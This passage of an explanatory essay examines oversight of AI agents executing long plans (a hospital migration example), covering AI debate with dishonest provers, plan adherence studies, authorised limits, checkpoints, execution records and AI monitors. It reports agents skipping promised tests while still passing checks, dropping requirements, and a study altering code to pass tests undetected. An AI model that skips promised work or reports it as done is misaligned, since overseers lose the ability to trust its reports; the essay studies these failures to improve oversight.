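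But a dishonest estimator could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a sound argument, by expressing a little doubt about each of many claims. The method therefore needs *stable* arguments. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. This must hold however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study therefore creates at most a 4% doubt about whether most studies favour the drug.

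A plan whose parts all have to work is much less stable. If the hospital migration needs all 40 modules, ρ is 40, so a 1% doubt about each module could amount to a 40% doubt about the plan. By contrast, suppose the planner cites 20 successful tests to show that the laboratory feed works, and the claim holds if at least 15 of those results are correct. Six would have to be wrong to defeat the claim, so ρ is 20/6, or about 3.3. The hospital group can make a claim easier to debate by asking for more evidence that supports it separately, but a long chain of necessary steps remains difficult to debate.

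The method is designed to reject any answer, even a correct one, if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a correct answer the safer mistake. They prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can limit that prover's reward on average, even if the argument is unstable. The proof that an honest prover can win also assumes that the prover knows the correct answers to all the smaller claims and that human judgement is right about the simplest ones. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original paper's definition of stability.

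In the proof, the computation the estimator needs also grows extremely quickly with the number of smaller claims in each round, so the prover can't submit 40 modules at once. Splitting the plan into three parts at each level would take eight levels to reach individual steps. If all three parts are necessary at every level, the developers might have to run about 3^8 = 6,561 debates before seeing a useful training signal.

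### Training debaters and approving one plan

The theorem shows that the training rewards favour correct answers on average, provided that training finds the right strategies. It doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular plan. It also wouldn't apply to a hospital group that bought two ordinary AI systems and had them follow these rules once.

Researchers have begun to study debate as a training method, with mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit when an AI system supplies the rewards. In its setup, a debater is told to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion, by lying if necessary. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that small errors in the judge's feedback can greatly reduce the accuracy of what the system learns, and that competing debaters can work less well than cooperating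 ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that how to apply their method to real language models is still an open question. They also suggest using machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and debate for less exact ones. The hospital group could similarly have a validator check the order of the steps and have AI systems debate whether the laboratory tests were realistic. When that debate comes down to which message format the analysers send, a person still has to check the analysers' output.

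## Approving in stages and holding execution to the plan

Suppose a check on Tuesday finds that the intensive care analysers send messages in a format the new laboratory feed accepts. On Thursday the vendor updates the analysers, which changes the format. On Saturday the agent carries out the plan exactly as approved, and the feed rejects every intensive care result. The reviewer judged the plan correctly, but conditions changed before the agent carried it out.

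Ambiguous wording can cause trouble even when nothing changes. "Test the new feed" could mean sending one invented blood result or 500 real ones, and the agent decides which. An agent may also drop requirements. One developer told Felder and colleagues about an agent that explained its requirements correctly and then left them out of its work. The researchers follow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, treating a plan as a resource that people and agents interpret as they act rather than a script that fixes what they do.

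*Adherence* is how closely execution follows the approved plan. Closer adherence isn't always better, since on Saturday the hospital group would have wanted the agent to stop. An approval therefore also needs *authorised limits*, which are the actions, resources and conditions it covers. The agent needs new approval to go beyond them. An approval may also need *checkpoints*, points in execution where work stops until a reviewer approves continuing.

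### A sample approval

For the first stage of the hospital plan, the reviewer might sign something like this:

> This approval covers steps 1 to 600 of version 7 of the migration plan, which copy the smallest hospital's records to the new system and test them there. It expires on 30 June. The agent may read the old databases, write to the new system's test area, and use up to 40% of the network link between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. It may repeat a failed copy up to three times. The agent may not delete or change anything in the old databases, switch off any feed, send patient data outside the group's network, or give any account new permissions. Work stops and needs new approval if two patients share a number, if the old and new systems differ by even one allergy record, if any patient's record is unavailable for more than ten minutes, if a vendor changes a connected system, or if the agent needs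 a step that version 7 doesn't contain. The reviewer read 150 of the 600 steps. A program checked the order of all 600, but nobody has examined the contents of the other 450.

With these limits, the reviewer knows that none of the 450 unread steps can delete an old record, provided that something other than the agent's good behaviour enforces the ban. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another said that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes wander off. The hospital group should give the agent an account without permission to delete from the old databases, so that even a deletion hidden in step 431 would fail.

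Permissions can't stop an agent from interpreting "test" too loosely, so the approval also needs measurable conditions that a program monitors. Limits can also be too tight. Without the sentence about failed copies, a connection dropped overnight would hold up the migration until the reviewer woke up.

### Promises that agents kept and broke

The study that compared Waypoint with ordinary plan modes also examined whether agents followed the plans. The researchers had agents carry out the 32 plans participants had accepted, without human help. They then traced 51 commitments, which were participants' requests that had entered the plans and could be checked afterwards. Of these, 22 corrected what the software should do, 18 asked for tests or other evidence, and 11 concerned how to build the software.

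The agents kept 42 of the 51 commitments: 31 of the 33 in Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans. Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plans concerned planned tests, a final verification, or delivering the work in small increments. One participant had asked for a final comparison of the result with every requirement, and the accepted plan included it, but the agent never did it. For the hospital's reviewer, skipping a promised test is the worst kind of omission, because that test is often the reason for approving steps that nobody has read.

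All 32 results passed the researchers' software tests, so the tests didn't reveal these omissions. One result passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Sixteen further attempts without a plan also passed.

If the 51 commitments were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between the two formats less than 1% of the time. But the commitments came from 13 people in 18 sessions, and one agent that stops early can break several at once. The formats also attracted different requests. The gap most likely arose because Waypoint tells the agent to attach evidence to each test before marking it complete, which makes tests harder to skip. The extra work raised the average cost of carrying out a plan from $3.29 to $4.15, and the average time from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes.

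### What happens to a plan during a long run

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured how closely programming agents followed a plan that nobody had negotiated. It analysed 21,120 attempts to fix real software bugs, though Felder and colleagues give the count as 16,991. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code, and check the repair. Four language models were tested with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan.

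The researchers scored each attempt on three fractions: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and how far it kept to planned phases without adding its own. The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, repairs it and submits the result without running either test gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, which looks moderately faithful even though the agent skipped all the testing. A hospital manager who saw only an adherence score could miss a similar omission.

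Adherence varied greatly between models. Devstral-small usually followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test when the bug was easy. Scores were 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems, but that comparison used only 31 bugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate in the model's input. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which supports this explanation.

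When the researchers deleted a phase from the standard plan, the agents generally fixed fewer bugs than they did with no plan. Part of this effect has little to do with planning, though. When they removed the reproducing test, the model DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formed commands in 349 of its 497 attempts and often couldn't continue.

Some departures helped. Without a plan, the agents fixed a few bugs that they had consistently failed to fix with the standard plan. Under that plan, they had written a faulty test, then kept changing correct or nearly correct code to satisfy it. *From Plan to Action* therefore treats adherence as something to monitor rather than maximise. Likewise, someone should look into any departure from the hospital plan, and the authorised limits should determine whether work stops in the meantime.

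Software can also intervene during the run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that agents drifted off course in 86% of attempts on the harder set of problems and 78% on the easier one. When an adviser program corrected the agent as it worked, the share of attempts in which drift blocked progress fell from 56% to 34% on the harder set and from 40% to 14% on the easier one.

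These plans were all short, generic instructions, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested are well behind today's best. A stronger model might follow a 4,000-step plan more faithfully, or it might be more likely to change the plan to try to improve it.

### When the plan replaces the review

Even so, five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its finished work. If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it and the code was good too. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Others disagreed, including a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked.

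Reading a plan is far quicker than reading code, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the habit may have done little harm. But some of them also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If an agent skips the tests listed in the plan, someone who relies on both shortcuts has checked almost nothing.

### Where work should stop

A checkpoint matters most just before a step that nobody can undo. If the hospital plan has 120 such steps, stopping before each would be tiresome, but the planner can often schedule them together. For example, if the hospital group keeps its old databases read-only for a month, one checkpoint at the end of the month can cover all the deletions.

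Another good place to stop is after a step that tests a major assumption. Suppose patient numbers might clash between hospitals, and the plan could test for this at step 50 instead of leaving staff to discover it at step 2,050. If the numbers do clash, testing early avoids 2,000 wasted steps. With a 10% chance of a clash, that saves 200 steps on average. If a check takes as much work as 20 steps, the average saving is ten times the work of checking.

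A checkpoint also has to come at a point where work can wait. If work stopped after the old laboratory feed was turned off but before the new one started, doctors would have no blood results while the reviewer decided whether to continue. The checkpoint should come before both steps, and the plan should include a way for the hospital to return to the old feed if the reviewer refused to continue.

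### How far apart to put the checks

Failures can also occur where nobody expects them, so it makes sense to check at regular intervals. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young worked out how often to save the progress of a long computation, balancing the time spent saving against the work that would have to be repeated after a crash.

His reasoning also applies to a plan. Let *c* be the work a check takes, measured in steps, λ the number of failures per step, and *T* the number of steps between checks.

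1. Spread over the steps in a stage, each check costs c/T per step.
2. A failure happens halfway through a stage on average, so the agent has to redo about T/2 steps. With λ failures per step, this costs λT/2 per step.
3. The total, c/T + λT/2, is smallest when its two parts are equal. That gives T = √(2c/λ).

If a check takes as much work as 20 steps and there is one failure per 1,000 steps, the interval T is √(2 × 20 × 1,000) = 200 steps. The 4,000-step plan would have about 20 stages. The checks would take as much work as 400 steps, and the agent would redo another 400, for a total of 800. Checking every 100 or every 400 steps would raise the total only to 1,000, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

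The formula assumes that every check finds the failure. A computer crash is obvious, but a reviewer can look at merged patient records and see nothing wrong. Suppose each check has a 57% chance of finding any failure that has happened so far. An average failure then goes unnoticed for about 1.25 stages instead of half a stage, and the best interval falls to about 126 steps, or 32 stages. This still assumes that each later check is an independent chance to notice the failure. If the reviewer doesn't know that patient numbers can clash, shortening the interval won't help.

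The calculation also assumes that the agent can restart from the first wrong step. If it has to return to the last checkpoint, each failure wastes a whole stage of work and the best interval is √(c/λ), or about 141 steps. The formula counts only wasted work, so it can't be used to decide how often to check for something that would injure a patient.

Twenty checks would also take a lot of the reviewer's time. If the hospital group still allowed only eight hours in total, spending 24 minutes on each check would leave no time to read the plan.

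### An experiment on when to confirm

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model and tested it with people. They first watched eight people use AI agents for tasks such as travel planning. The participants usually checked whether the result was right, traced the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

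The model estimates how long all this will take for each possible position of the next check. It adds up three things:

- the time to confirm the work at that point;
- the time the rest of the task will take if everything so far is right, multiplied by the chance that it is;
- for each step that could contain the first mistake, the time to find the mistake, correct it, redo the work and finish the task, multiplied by the chance that the first mistake is there.

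A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the check positions that give the lowest expected time. Unlike Young's formula, the model allows each step its own error rate, so the program can place more checks where the agent is less reliable.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps. Checks at the positions the model chose reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

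Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Every trial in this comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checks would only slow those down, so the average saving in practice would probably be smaller.

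The model also assumes that people recognise a wrong result and find its cause, but in the earlier observations they missed an error in five of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues counted only the time spent, and suggest that future work should add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the estimated error rate. For the hospital plan, these compulsory checks would matter more than the regular ones.

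### Comparing the work with the approval

At a checkpoint, the reviewer needs to know what the agent has done. An *execution record* lists this and, ideally, matches each item to part of the approved plan. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 tests and other criteria. The agents marked 161 as complete, attaching evidence such as the output of a command, and left open the 49 that needed human judgement. No participant looked at these records, so the study can't show whether they would have helped anyone notice a broken commitment.

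Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how well people use such records to find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that used a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the first study, ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

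For the last study, the researchers built a record that listed the task's requirements, which of them the agent had met, and the agent's assumptions. Each entry linked to the relevant screenshot and passage in the log. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with this record and 271 with the ordinary log.

They were hardly more accurate, judging 77% of answers correctly with the new record and 73% without it. Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new record and 3.6 without it.

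Part of the reason may be that the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log recorded it as done, even if it wasn't. A green tick then makes the agent's mistake more convincing. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of that process and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between formats. All of these figures are rough because each study had only 12 participants.

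Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied answers to questions, and nobody in their experiments had approved a long plan. Still, the hospital group can avoid the problem with the ticks by having a program build the record from the databases' own logs. The record should list departures from the plan first, then promised tests that have no evidence. The agent can add explanations, but the reviewer should be able to see which entries are supported only by the agent's statements.

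AI monitors may help find the entries that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, changed programs so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed the existing tests. In one example, they changed an evaluation that had required an exact match so that it accepted similar answers. A hospital agent could loosen its comparison of allergy lists in the same way, and the counts would still agree.

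Sun and colleagues also used real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. They tested eight models as monitors. In most settings, the models identified important decisions and found the evidence better when a program had first grouped that evidence by what the agent or the code was doing. But in the real sessions, the best score for identifying the decision was only about 0.52 out of 1. The researchers didn't measure whether the monitors' findings helped people catch more errors.

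### Money already spent

Staged approval lets the reviewer refuse later stages, but refusing may be harder by then. In a 1985 study by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people imagined that their company had spent 90% of the budget for a new aircraft when a rival began selling a better one. About 85% chose to spend the rest to finish the project. When the question didn't mention earlier spending, only 17% chose to spend the same amount on an aircraft that was worse than a rival's.

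It can be sensible to finish a system that nobody would start building today. At the nineteenth of 20 checkpoints, for example, finishing the hospital migration costs only a twentieth of the total. This makes it hard to tell good reasons for continuing from bad ones. The hospital group can write down in advance which results will stop the work, test the most doubtful assumptions first, and give the decision to someone who didn't approve the earlier stages.

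This objection is a weak argument for a single approval, because the group would then spend the whole budget before another review. It is much stronger against a reviewer who approves a doubtful first stage because "we can always stop later". If staging lowers the standard for starting, the hospital can end up worse off than it would have been with one careful decision.

### Harmless stages with a harmful end

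Each stage can look acceptable when the reviewer compares it only with the one before. Suppose the hospital group copies its records in the first stage, retrains its staff in the second, and lets the contract for the old system lapse in the third. In the fourth, the reviewer learns that the new system can't store some of the old scans. Every earlier approval was reasonable, but the group must now either lose the scans or pay for a system that nobody knows how to run anymore.

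The usual reply is that the reviewer should approve the outline and the final state first, then approve each stage as part of that whole. At every checkpoint, the reviewer should compare the work with the original goal, add up the effects of all stages so far, and ask how hard it would be to go back. In the example, the reviewer would treat ending the contract as an irreversible step with its own checkpoint, and approve it only if all scans would remain readable.

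The reply works for harm that somebody can describe beforehand. It works less well if nobody has thought of the scans, or if a hostile planner has arranged the stages so that each one justifies the next. Staging can't replace a review of the whole plan, and a reviewer who has time for only one should usually review the whole plan.

### Twenty more decisions

Reviewers are also more likely to stop paying attention when there are more checkpoints. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused dangerous commands less often as they handled more requests. A reviewer who has approved 15 checkpoints without finding a problem may approve the sixteenth without checking it carefully.

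Making 20 decisions over several weeks is very different from answering 50 requests in one coding session, and each checkpoint can bring new evidence, such as the results of a trial at one hospital. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of participants disagreed that intermediate checks disrupted their work. But their sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so this isn't much evidence about how disruptive a reviewer would find the twentieth check. None of the studies described here followed reviewers through a long plan in stages.

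The hospital group can have a program approve routine checkpoints when every measurable condition holds, and keep the reviewer for decisions that need judgement. It can also occasionally plant a flaw at a checkpoint to see whether the reviewer still notices. If the reviewer has the time and attention for only six careful checks, the group should first drop those scheduled at regular intervals. It should keep the early test of patient numbers and the checks before the old feed is switched off, before the contract lapses and before anyone deletes the old records.
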